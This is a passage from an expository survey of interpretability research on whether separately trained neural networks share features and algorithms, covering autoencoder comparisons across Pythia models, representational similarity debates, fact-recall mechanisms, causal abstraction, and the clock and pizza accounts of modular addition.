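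The low maximum is most likely due to a problem with the autoencoders or with counting every value above zero as active. Two features that respond to the same single word should overlap almost completely, and Wang and colleagues found many near-perfect pairs in similar models, but this search over 12,288 features found none. The 99.98% therefore doesn't show that the two designs learn nearly the same features, or that they differ.

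### Rotating one Pythia model onto another

Two models trained from different seeds behave similarly but have their own coordinates, so one might be close to a rotated copy of the other. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) tested this on nine Pythia-70m models with different seeds. McCann trained an autoencoder on one model, applied it to the residual streams of the others, and measured the explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always predicting the average vector.

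Without alignment, the autoencoder did worse than predicting the average in all the later layers, with scores as low as −2.11. McCann then fitted one rotation for each pair of models at each point in the network, which raised the scores to between 0.85 and 0.99. The fitted rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones, which makes sense if nothing in the design or the training favours one set of coordinates.

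Good reconstruction is weaker evidence of shared features than it seems. In a much smaller model that McCann trained on nested brackets, the same kind of autoencoder scored 0.976 to 0.990 on the rotated activations of other seeds and 0.94 to 0.98 on random noise with the mean and covariance of real activations. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct vectors quite well even when they contain no meaningful features, as long as they vary in the same directions and by the same amounts as real activations.

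McCann also checked whether each feature was active on the same tokens in different Pythia models. The average correlation rose from almost zero (0.01 to 0.08, depending on the layer) to between 0.25 and 0.44 after rotation. At most half of the features in any layer reached 0.5. If one model were an exact rotated copy of another, every feature would have a correlation of 1 after rotation. Rotation therefore explains part of the difference between the models, but much of it remains, even though they share a design and training data.

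One of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with the rest. Before any rotation, at least 99% of autoencoder features in the intermediate layers had a partner in the other model's dictionary with a decoder cosine above 0.5, and the average was above 0.9. McCann concludes that the decoders agree while the encoders read from rotated coordinates. But decoder directions have to add up to the model's vectors, so if one model's vectors are randomly rotated relative to the other's, its decoder directions should be too. The best match among 4,096 random directions would usually have a cosine below 0.2. Perhaps the decoders agree because the autoencoders started from the same random values and many decoder directions barely moved during training, in which case the agreement isn't evidence that the models share features.

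The causal evidence is incomplete. McCann built directions for sentiment, for the size of numbers and for names from one Pythia model and added them unchanged to the others. These directions disturbed the other models' outputs 1.8 to 10 times as much as the first model's, so an unaligned direction has a different effect rather than none. According to the paper's abstract, such directions transfer after rotation, but the steering experiments cover only unrotated ones. In the small bracket model, McCann aligned the weights of separately trained copies as closely as possible and used one copy to predict how much removing each component would harm another. The predictions correlated with the measured harm at only 0.52 to 0.69, although the copies behaved almost identically.

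### Similarity of whole representations

Another approach compares the overall layout of two models' vectors rather than individual features. Two common measures are centred kernel alignment (CKA) and mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. CKA centres each model's vectors, takes the inner products between all pairs of inputs, and measures how similar the two resulting tables are. Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap finds the $k$ inputs closest to each input in each model and measures the share that the two lists have in common. Rotation changes neither distances nor inner products, so a model and its rotated copy get a perfect score on both. Barez and colleagues look to measures of this kind for evidence of strong universality.

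Much of the recent debate about whether models share features concerns the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as networks become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from text and others from images. The main evidence was that more capable language models arrange their representations more like vision models do.

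In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that greater width and depth raise models' similarity scores without any real similarity. Wider models get higher CKA because unrelated vectors with many entries look somewhat alike when there are few inputs to compare. Deeper models score higher because researchers usually report the best score over all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled which caption went with which image, repeated the whole search for the best pair of layers, and measured how far the real score exceeded the shuffled ones. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, this lowered the correlation between CKA and language ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which inputs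 are close to each other but not on the overall geometry, and called this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

The neighbour result also depends on the number of inputs. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) found that the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when the number of inputs rose from 1,024 to 15 million and $k$ stayed at 10. With few inputs, a picture of a car may have only one other car near it, so that car is a neighbour in both models. With millions, the nearest neighbours can be cars in the same pose in one model and cars of the same make in the other. When $k$ grew in proportion to the number of inputs, the overlap stayed stable, so the models do share broad categories.

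Two replies dispute what these results mean. One, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026), argues that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once: whether they compared nearby inputs or all of them, and whether they compared relations or exact distances. The paper uses a network of shortest links that connects all the inputs, and finds that models also converge at the global scale on which inputs are linked, but much less on the lengths of the links.

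Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that about 88% of the links shared by two models join an input to its nearest neighbour, so the measure is less global than it looks. They also object that correcting the best score over all layers can remove a real trend, because chance similarity in CKA grows with the number of dimensions a layer effectively uses. In the LLaMA-1 family, the correction turned an upward trend with size (0.68) into a downward one (−0.85). When Shi and colleagues fixed the layers in advance, the corrected trend kept its original direction. Whether models converge globally therefore remains open.

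Philosophers have also objected that the Platonic hypothesis lacks a criterion for distinguishing what an activation represents from what it merely correlates with (*The Concept of Representation in ML*, 2026), and a similarity score can't supply one.

Most of this dispute is about pairing language with vision, and the case for similarity between language models is stronger. In Koepke and colleagues' tests, pairs of models that shared a modality, including two sizes of OpenLLaMA, kept overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 on the larger collections. But similarity between language models can be high for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 16 language models on 800 reasoning problems and found that untrained models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864 with each other, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. Pairs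 of trained models were also more similar on problems where their answers differed (0.951) than where they agreed (0.906). A high CKA between two models processing prompts about Merkel therefore doesn't show that both have learned to represent her mother tongue, let alone that they use the same algorithm.

### Features that represent facts

Work on relation decoding comes closer to the features that fact recall needs. Hernandez and colleagues found in 2023 that a simple formula can often approximate how a language model gets from a subject to an object. As *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025) summarises it, each relation $r$ has one matrix and one constant vector, which work for every subject $s$:

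$$f_r(s) = W_r v_s + b_r$$

Here $v_s$ is the model's vector for the subject. If $r$ is "mother tongue", the formula should turn Merkel's vector into one for "German" and Emmanuel Macron's into one for "French". Sen Sharma and colleagues used this method when comparing Mamba and Pythia.

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) tested five language models and found that a linear decoder could recover facts from the subject's vector in all of them. The score was the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always ranks first and 0.5 if it always ranks second. Averaged over the models, the best layer scored 0.69 for facts about people, 0.58 for companies and 0.44 for films. The vectors entering the first layer contained much less of this information than those in the middle and later layers, which fits the enrichment stage of the three-stage account.

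This shows that all five models make the answer available in a similar form, but not that they represent the same property. A linear decoder for mother tongue would work even on the country model, which doesn't represent mother tongues, because a matrix can turn "Germany" into "German" as easily as it can copy "German". The decoder would fail only for exceptions like Kissinger, and with few of them in the data, its score would barely drop.

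The mechanism also needs features for the relation. Popovič and Färber looked for these in three Llama models and one Qwen3 model. They recorded what each attention head added to the residual stream just before the model named the object. They then trained linear classifiers, called probes, on five examples of each of five relations to identify which relation the text expressed. The probes were right 90 to 91% of the time for the Llama models and 90% for Qwen3, compared with 20% for guessing. Probes on the combined output of the attention module were less accurate, at 84 to 87% for the Llama models and 75% for Qwen3, so separating the heads preserves useful information, especially in Qwen3. When the probes could use only what the heads had read from the last token of the subject's name, accuracy fell to about 65% in all four models.

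The results are strikingly consistent across the two families, but each model had its own probes, and two probes can reach the same accuracy by using different information. Popovič and Färber also stress that tracing a decision back to heads and words explains the probe, not the model. For example, a head could contain a clear signal for "mother tongue" that no later component uses.

Language models can share information that they make little use of. Usama and Chang trained probes to predict from one model's activations whether it would answer a reasoning problem correctly, then applied them to other models. The transferred probes were right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. When Usama and Chang removed the information that the probes relied on, only 1.5 to 5.5% of the models' answers changed.

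None of these studies matches a recall feature in one language model with a feature in another and then shows that both have the same causal effect. Wang and colleagues matched features, but not those for facts in particular, and the relation studies found information about facts in several models without matching it between them. Researchers could combine these methods by fitting a map between two models on ordinary text. They would then find the change in the first model's vector at "Merkel" that replaces Germany with France, translate it with the map, and add it to the second model's vector at the same token. If the second model's answer switched to "French", they would need to compare the effect with that of a random change of the same size, and check that its answers about Merkel's profession and party stayed the same. They would also have to repeat the test on people like Kissinger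 to find out whether the translated change had altered a country or a language.

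## Sameness of algorithm

Shared features don't show whether two networks follow the same steps, as the direct and country models illustrate. Researchers usually use causal abstraction to find out which steps a network follows. They write the proposed algorithm as a small causal model and check whether changing one of its variables has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network.

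### Matching interventions

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a causal model as a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. For the mother-tongue prompts, the country model's algorithm needs only three variables, the subject $S$, the country $C$ and the answer $A$:

$$C = \text{country}(S), \qquad A = \text{main language}(C)$$

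The network is also a causal model, with its activations as the variables. To compare the two, a researcher needs a map $\tau$ that translates the network's state into values of the algorithm's variables, and a map $\omega$ that pairs interventions on the network with interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm abstracts the network if, for every intervention $i$ that the researcher allows,

$$\tau(\text{Run}(N_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

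Here $N_i$ is the network after the intervention, $H_{\omega(i)}$ is the algorithm after the matching intervention, and Run gives the resulting values of all the variables. Changing the network and then translating its state must give the same result as making the matching change in the algorithm.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this equation doesn't specify where the network represents each variable. A constructive abstraction adds that information by assigning each variable a separate, non-overlapping set of activations and leaving the remaining activations unassigned.

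The usual test is an interchange intervention, which sets a variable to the value it has on another input. Suppose a researcher suspects that $C$ corresponds to certain directions in the residual stream at "Merkel" after layer 15. The test has four steps.

1. Run the algorithm on "The mother tongue of Emmanuel Macron is", which gives $C$ = France. Then run it on the Merkel prompt with $C$ held at France. It predicts "French".
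2. Run the network on the Macron prompt and store the part of the vector at "Macron" that lies along the chosen directions.
3. Run the network on the Merkel prompt, replace only that part of the vector at "Merkel", and let the computation continue.
4. Compare the network's answer with the algorithm's prediction.

As before, only the country model switches to "French". The procedure is activation patching with a prediction made in advance. Researchers repeat it over many pairs of prompts, and the share of cases where the output matches the prediction is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

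One match isn't strong evidence, because the direct model would also switch to "French" if the chosen directions also carried the mother tongue. A better test is to patch from Kissinger's prompt into Macron's. The answer should become "English" if the directions carry the country and the network uses it, become "German" if they carry the mother tongue, and stay "French" if the network doesn't use the directions.

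By this standard, two networks share an algorithm if the same small model abstracts both, with a separate map for each network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) instead defines equivalence using the sets of implementations that each explanation allows.

### Looking up the object or adding votes

In the three-stage account, recall ends with a look-up, in which the relation determines what the attention heads extract from the subject's vector. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, proposed an algorithm that works more like voting. The subject and the relation each raise the scores of several words, and the right object wins because it gets votes from both. For subject $s$, relation $r$ and candidate object $o$, the two algorithms compute

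$$\text{look-up: } \text{score}(o) = w_{s,r}(o), \qquad \text{additive: } \text{score}(o) = u_s(o) + v_r(o)$$

In the look-up, $w$ depends on the subject and relation together. In the additive algorithm, the subject's votes $u$ don't depend on the relation, and the relation's votes $v$ don't depend on the subject.

Chughtai and colleagues worked mainly with Pythia-2.8b and a small handwritten set of prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They kept the prompts for which the right answer was among the model's ten highest-scoring tokens. Because the final vector is a sum of outputs and the step from it to the scores is nearly linear, they could calculate how much each head directly added to each token's score. They also split each head's contribution by the tokens it had read from. From these results, they identified three types of head.

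- **Subject heads** drew over ten times as much of their average contribution to the right answer from the subject's tokens as from the relation's. They extracted the same attributes whatever the prompt asked for. When the prompt asked which country Michael Jordan is from, one of them still raised "basketball".
- **Relation heads** had the opposite ratio. They raised many objects of the right type, such as a range of capital cities, without favouring the right one. Patching the most important of these heads didn't reduce performance on average, which suggests that they don't depend on the subject.
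- **Mixed heads** drew on both sources and raised the right object more than others of its type.

The MLP modules at the last position also raised the scores of many objects of the right type. Chughtai and colleagues call a mechanism additive if several components independently raise the right answer's score, raise different sets of words, and reinforce each other on the right answer, even if no component would rank it first alone. They compare this to a test for divisibility by 6 that gives a number one point if it is divisible by 2 and one point if it is divisible by 3, then subtracts 1.5, so that only multiples of 6 score above zero.

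The outputs of a transformer's components always add up in the residual stream, so the addition itself isn't the discovery. The important evidence is that some heads ignore the relation and others ignore the subject. But mixed heads don't fit a purely additive algorithm so well, and no purely additive algorithm could recall every combination of facts. Suppose one person was born in Hamburg and died in Berlin, and another was born in Berlin and died in Hamburg. To get the first person right, the two relations' votes must satisfy

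$$v_{\text{born}}(\text{Hamburg}) + v_{\text{died}}(\text{Berlin}) > v_{\text{born}}(\text{Berlin}) + v_{\text{died}}(\text{Hamburg})$$

because the person's own votes cancel when we add the two requirements. To get the second person right, the same inequality must hold in reverse. A model that answers all four questions correctly must therefore let the relation affect what it takes from the subject at least some of the time. Pythia probably combines the two algorithms, and Chughtai and colleagues' preliminary results suggest that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

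Two invented models show how to distinguish the algorithms when the answer is the same. The table gives their scores on the Merkel prompt.

| Word | Additive model: votes from "Merkel" | Additive model: votes from "mother tongue" | Additive model: total | Look-up model: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 4 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| politician | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Berlin | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| English | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

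Both models answer "German". We can then run each model on "The profession of Angela Merkel is", store everything that the last position reads from her name, and use it to replace what that position reads from her name in the mother-tongue run. In the additive model, her name supplies the same votes in both runs, so the total for "German" stays at 6. In the look-up model, the last position now receives her profession, so "politician" scores 6 and "German" scores 0. A real model with mixed heads would probably give a result between these two, which makes it harder to say whether two such models share an algorithm.

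### The clock and the pizza

The clearest test of algorithmic sameness comes from much simpler networks trained on modular addition, where numbers wrap around, so 10 + 3 = 1 on a 12-hour clock. Researchers can check every possible input to these networks and train hundreds of copies, but they have still disagreed for years about whether the networks use one algorithm or several.

Neel Nanda and colleagues first worked out how a small transformer did this with 113 hours on the clock. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai and colleagues generalised the result to mathematical groups, such as the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, where the task is to combine two rearrangements into one. Their algorithm represents each rearrangement $a$ as a matrix $\rho(a)$, multiplies the matrices for the two inputs, and compares the product with every possible answer $c$:

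$$\text{score}(c) = \text{tr}\left(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\right)$$

The trace (tr) is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and this one is largest when $c$ is the right answer. In their main network, scores of this form from just two families of matrices explained 84.8% of the variation in the output scores. Keeping only that part of the output reduced the network's error on test data (its loss) by 70%. They rejected strong universality because networks with different random seeds learned different families of matrices, in different numbers and orders.

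*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) then argued that networks trained on modular addition don't even share an algorithm. For addition modulo $p$, the two algorithms it describes both begin by placing each number $a$ on a circle at $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$, where $w = 2\pi k/p$ and $k$ is a whole number the network learns in training.

The clock algorithm multiplies the coordinates of the two inputs to add their angles, using identities such as $\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$. The pizza algorithm averages the two points instead, which gives a point inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have their averages on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by working out which pair of opposite "slices" the average is in. This requires absolute values, which MLP modules can easily compute, but no multiplication. The resulting scores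 are

$$\text{clock: } \cos w(a+b-c), \qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w(a+b-c)$$

Both scores are largest when $c$ is the right answer, but the pizza score also depends on how far apart the two inputs are. The table shows the right answer's score on a 12-hour clock with $k = 1$.

| Sum | Clock score | Pizza score |
|---|---|---|
| 7 + 6 = 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 8 + 5 = 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
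| 10 + 3 = 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 7 + 1 = 8 | 1 | 0 |

Numbers on opposite sides of the clock, such as 7 and 1, average to the centre, where the slices meet. Networks compensate for this by using several circles with different values of $k$, so a pair opposite on one circle is closer together on another.

Zhong and colleagues trained networks on addition modulo 59 and compared a standard transformer with one whose attention weights were all fixed at the same value. The right answer's score depended strongly on the distance between the inputs in the fixed-attention network but much less in the standard one. On a measure of independence from distance that ranges from 0 to 1, the fixed-attention network scored 0.17 and the standard one 0.85. When they isolated single circles in the fixed-attention network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its scores, compared with 75% for the clock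 formula. They also trained networks with intermediate amounts of learned attention and found that increasing the amount produced a fairly sharp switch from pizza to clock.

Even so, the two algorithms didn't account for all the models. Only about 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, and some of those seemed to be hybrids.

### Two accounts of the same group networks

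The clock and pizza algorithms were supposed to belong to different networks. But Stander, Yu and colleagues (*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, 2023) disagreed with Chughtai and colleagues about which algorithm was learned by networks of the same design trained on the same task. They found neurons that divide rearrangements into sets called cosets. For example, one coset contains every rearrangement that puts object 5 in position 1. With five objects and five positions, there are 25 such cosets, and knowing which of them contain a rearrangement is enough to identify it. On this account, the network combines partial information from many cosets instead of multiplying matrices.

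*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) concluded that both accounts were incomplete. It found that the matrices described by Chughtai and colleagues permute a finite set of vectors in the network's weights, which connects the matrices to the cosets.

"Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations: A Case Study with Group Operations" tests explanations of how networks work by turning each one into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum for a network's accuracy. A good explanation should give a high guarantee in less time than trying all 14,400 pairs of inputs. The program based on the paper's own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks and ran three times as fast as trying every pair. The paper could not get any useful guarantee from earlier explanations alone. This is good evidence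 that its explanation is more complete, although more than half of the networks didn't reach the 95% guarantee.

### A shared template and a shared shape

Two later papers argued that clock and pizza networks are also alike. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, described both as versions of one template based on the Chinese remainder theorem, by which a number can be identified from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13.

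A clock with 59 hours can't use exact remainders this way because 59 is prime. McCracken and colleagues argue that networks use an approximate version, in which each circle narrows the answer to a set of nearby candidates and several circles together identify the answer. McCracken and colleagues compare clock and pizza to two programs that search a graph in the same order but store their data differently.

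Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, went further and argued that the networks' internal representations have the same shape. They grouped the first-layer neurons by circle and modelled each neuron's input as

$$\cos(\theta_a + \phi_L) + \cos(\theta_b + \phi_R)$$

where $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$ are the angles of the two inputs, and $\phi_L$ and $\phi_R$ are shifts that the neuron learns. If the two shifts are equal in every neuron, the whole group depends on just two numbers, $\cos\theta_a + \cos\theta_b$ and $\sin\theta_a + \sin\theta_b$. Across all input pairs, these form a disc, which is the pizza representation. If the shifts are independent, the group needs four numbers and forms a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Neither case gives the clock representation, which would require products of the two inputs' coordinates.

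They then examined a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In each network, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variation in a group of first-layer neurons, and both networks formed the pizza disc. Across 703 trained networks, those with learned attention and those with fixed attention had nearly the same distribution of inputs that activated neurons most strongly. The distance between the two distributions was 0.02, where 0 means identical, compared with about 0.10 to 0.12 between either one and the distribution for a simpler network that only adds the two inputs' vectors. The small difference between learned and fixed attention was still statistically significant.

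Whether clock and pizza networks count as the same therefore depends on what we compare.

| What we compare | Verdict on clock and pizza networks |
|---|---|
| Their answers | Same |
| How the right answer's score depends on the distance between the inputs | Different, according to Zhong and colleagues |
| The shape of their first-layer representations | Same, according to Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues |
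| The general template | Same, according to McCracken and colleagues |

The reversal was partly a correction of fact, because the supposed clock network turned out to have a pizza disc in its first layer. But the difference that Zhong and colleagues measured in the output scores is real, and they had said that they identified the pizza algorithm by its output pattern, not by the circuit that computes it. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compare shapes instead, and their standard is quite broad. They count a network with a torus in the same class because the disc is a projection of the torus, even though the projection discards information about which input was which.

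We could reconcile the two accounts of recall in the same way, by saying that both the look-up and the additive model combine evidence from the subject and the relation to select an object. But that description doesn't predict what will happen when we replace what the last position reads from Merkel's name.

### When any algorithm fits

A more basic problem with causal abstraction is that it may count every network as running every algorithm that gives the same answers. This argument is based on a theorem in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025).

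1. A network implements an algorithm if some map from its activations to the algorithm's variables makes their interchange interventions match.
2. The definition places no limit on how complicated the map can be.
3. Suppose a network gives the same answers as an algorithm and has room for its variables. Suppose also that every layer keeps different inputs distinct, and that some setting of each layer's activations produces each possible answer. Then a suitable map exists.
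4. Real networks come close to meeting these conditions.
5. So a network implements practically every algorithm that gives its answers.

If so, two models that compute the same function always share an algorithm, and saying that they share one adds no information. The theorem also assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, as text inputs can.

A complicated enough map can fit the country algorithm to the original direct model, even though that model doesn't represent countries. Each person's vector is different, so the map can label Merkel's vector "Germany". When the experimenter changes the label to "France", the map runs in reverse and returns a vector that makes the model answer "French". The interventions match only because the map contains the list of countries that the model lacks.

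The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued decades ago that, if implementation is defined loosely enough, ordinary physical systems implement many different computations. David Chalmers replied that a system's parts must also have the right causal relations to each other. Geiger and colleagues regard the new theorem as a stronger version of Putnam and Searle's argument, because the maps it constructs satisfy causal conditions of this kind.

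Sutter and colleagues also tested how easily such maps can be learned. One test used the name-tracking task that Venkatesh also used, in which the model has to work out who receives something. The algorithm had a single internal variable for the order of the names. With a flexible non-linear map, they reached almost perfect interchange intervention accuracy on Pythia models of several sizes, including two that couldn't do the task and untrained models with random weights. This result goes beyond the theorem, which covers only networks that give the right answers.

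But they couldn't fit every algorithm in practice. On another task, in which a network decides whether two pairs of objects are both matching or both mismatched, one proposed algorithm stayed at around 50% accuracy with every type of map. They attribute this to the limited capacity of their non-linear map.

### Restricting the map

The natural reply is to reject the second premise and limit which maps count. Each limit depends on an assumption about how networks work.

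| Restriction | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Each variable must have its own neurons | Networks store separate variables in separate neurons |
| The map must be linear | Networks encode variables along directions or in flat subspaces |
| The map must work on inputs that the researcher didn't use to fit it | The network handles new inputs by the same steps |
| Simpler maps are better | A simple map is closer to how the network uses its own activations |

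Requiring each of an algorithm's variables to be stored in separate neurons is too strict. Geiger and colleagues report that earlier work on the matching-pairs task couldn't align a trained network's neurons with the algorithm's variables directly, but could after rotating the activations. Applying the same requirement to the entries of the residual stream could make a model and its rotated copy count as running different algorithms.

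Linear maps allow for rotation and are the most common choice. Sutter and colleagues found that accuracy under a linear map rose during training roughly in step with the model's ability to do the name task, while accuracy under the most flexible map was nearly perfect from the start. That makes the linear result look more informative, though Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that they can't justify this intuition formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher on the task than the model itself, so even a linear map may compute part of the answer.

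Geiger and colleagues know of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model encodes non-linearly. But researchers have found one in small recurrent networks that repeat sequences, where a vector's direction indicates a symbol and its length indicates the symbol's position. If a language model encoded countries non-linearly, a linear map would miss them, and we might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use countries.

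Testing on new inputs detects maps that have memorised their examples. When Sutter and colleagues fitted the non-linear map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. The test suits fact recall because a map that has only memorised each person's country will fail on people it hasn't seen. It won't detect a map that turns "German" into "Germany", though, so the test set also needs people like Kissinger.

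Anyone who prefers simple maps has to decide how much accuracy to give up for simplicity, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide. Researchers who used probes argued over the same tradeoff years earlier and never settled it.

Geiger and colleagues instead accept the loose definition. They argue that a network can implement an algorithm in this minimal sense even if the algorithm explains little about the network. Their example is a circuit for the matching-pairs task that compares the first pair but never separately compares the second, and computes the final answer directly from all four objects. The result for the second pair can still be calculated from the circuit's other values, so under a suitable map the circuit implements an algorithm that compares each pair separately.

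For a fixed set of inputs, they think little more can be asked of a causal explanation. But researchers nearly always want to know what a network will do in new situations, which requires the map to follow how the network works. They cite a study in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how models would handle changed versions of a task, such as comparing prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

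Under this reply, the question becomes whether the map helps with prediction rather than whether a suitable map exists, and the answer again depends on what we want to predict. The reply also suggests a way to test a claim about two recall models. A researcher would fit the same class of map to both models, using the same people, and test both maps on people left out of the fitting. Fitting the maps to untrained copies of each model would show how much of the agreement the maps can produce by themselves.

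## Testing for a shared algorithm without describing it first

Researchers have to think of an algorithm before they can test for it by causal abstraction. For fact recall, that means guessing whether a model goes through the subject's country, adds up votes, or does something nobody has proposed yet. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a way to check whether two networks share an algorithm without describing it. If it works, someone who has explained recall in a small model could check whether the explanation also applies to a large one without analyzing the large model from scratch.

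Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that several algorithms can fit one circuit and several circuits can fit one algorithm. Sun and Toneva therefore compare sets of networks instead of individual ones.

### Comparing explanations by the networks that fit them

An *interpretation* here means an explanation of a network in the form of a small causal model. The model has a fixed set of variables, such as subject, country and answer, and matches the network under interventions. An *implementation* of an interpretation is a network that the interpretation fits. To make this precise, a researcher has to fix the network's design and the kinds of map allowed between its activations and the model's variables. The implementations are then all the versions of the network for which some allowed map makes the interpretation fit.

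Two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. For example, one interpretation might go from the subject to a country and then to a language, while another uses a capital city instead of a country. If every country has exactly one capital, these are equivalent, because relabelling each country as its capital, such as Germany as Berlin, turns one into the other. "Look up the mother tongue" is not equivalent to either, because a model that goes directly from the subject to the language implements it without representing countries.

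Real interpretations may be only roughly equivalent, so Sun and Toneva define a distance between them. Let $I_1$ and $I_2$ be the two sets of implementations, and let $d(F,G)$ measure how much the internal activations of networks $F$ and $G$ differ on the task. The distance between the interpretations is

$$d_{\text{interp}} = \max\left(\sup_{F \in I_1}\inf_{G \in I_2} d(F,G),\ \ \sup_{G \in I_2}\inf_{F \in I_1} d(F,G)\right)$$

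This is the furthest that any network in either set is from its nearest neighbour in the other set. The *interpretive compression* of an interpretation is the largest distance between two of its own implementations:

$$\kappa = \sup_{F, F' \in I} d(F,F')$$

Suppose the implementations were points on a line, at 0, 1 and 2 for one interpretation and at 1, 2 and 5 for the other. The point at 5 is 3 away from the nearest point in the other set, and no other point in either set has a larger gap, so the distance between the sets is 3. The compressions are 2 and 4.

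Compression measures how much networks can differ and still fit the same interpretation. An interpretation that specifies the whole circuit and allows only one map has a single implementation, so its compression is zero. The interpretation "turn a name into a language", with unlimited maps, fits every network that gives the right answers, so its compression is as large as possible.

### Why the level of detail has to be fixed

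If we don't choose the variables and require only that the same description fit two networks at some level of detail, any two networks that give the same answers count as sharing an algorithm. Sun and Toneva prove this and give three constructions, each of which connects two such networks.

- We can describe each network by its prompts and answers alone, and allow interventions on nothing else. The two descriptions are then identical.
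- We can build a third network that runs both circuits side by side and averages their outputs. Each of the original circuits is then a correct description of this one network.
- If each circuit contains a variable that never affects the output, we can relabel one circuit as the other. The unused variable has room for a coded copy of all the other circuit's working variables, because a single real number can encode any finite list of real numbers.

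The direct and country models would therefore share an algorithm on any set of prompts that left out people like Kissinger. The result resembles the earlier one about unlimited maps, but here the freedom to choose the description is enough to cause the problem. It also gives a mathematical reason to accept that somebody has to choose the level of detail at which to compare models.

### The Congruity score

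Nobody can list every implementation of an unknown algorithm, so Sun and Toneva generate a sample of them by altering parts of a model that the task doesn't depend on. If overwriting an attention head doesn't change the model's answers, the altered model is a new network but presumably still uses the same algorithm. Their procedure, Congruity, has five steps.

1. Find the components of model 1 that don't matter for the task, and alter them to make two variants of the model.
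2. Do the same for model 2.
3. Run all the variants on the same prompts and record their hidden vectors.
4. Check whether a variant of model 1 is at least as close to the other variant of model 1 as it is to a variant of model 2. Then repeat the check starting from model 2.
5. Repeat the whole process many times, and calculate the share of checks in which a model's own variant was closer. Call these shares $p_1$ and $p_2$.

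$$\text{congruity} = 1 - |p_1 + p_2 - 1|$$

The distance in step 4 is the error that remains after the best linear map is applied to one model's vectors to match the other's, measured in whichever direction gives the larger error. The definition allows maps that rotate the vectors but not maps that stretch them, so a model and its rotated copy should score close to 1.

If the two models' variants are thoroughly mixed, a model's own variant will be closer about half the time, and the score will be near 1. If each model's variants form a separate group, a model's own variant will nearly always be closer, and the score will be near 0. The table gives three invented cases.

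| How the variants are arranged | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | Congruity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate groups | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.06 |
| One mixed group | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| A tight cluster surrounded by a wide shell | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The last case is a weakness in the formula. Suppose model 1's variants are all nearly identical, while model 2's are scattered widely around them. Each variant of model 1 is always closer to model 1's other variants than to model 2's, but each variant of model 2 is also closer to model 1's variants than to the rest of its own set. The score is perfect even though the two sets have nothing in common. Reporting $p_1$ and $p_2$ separately would reveal the problem.

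The score also depends on how large the experimenter's alterations are. If they are tiny, each model's variants will be almost identical, and any two separately trained models will score near 0, even if they use the same algorithm. If the alterations are large enough to outweigh the models' other differences, the variants of different models can become indistinguishable and score near 1. Sun and Toneva accept that the choice of alterations determines the level at which the method compares models. The experimenter therefore still chooses that level, though the choice is harder to see than it would be in a written algorithm.

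### Six ways to recognise a permutation

To test the score where they knew the right answer, Sun and Toneva built transformers that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for this. Four sort the list first, and the other two look for duplicates by comparing or counting elements.

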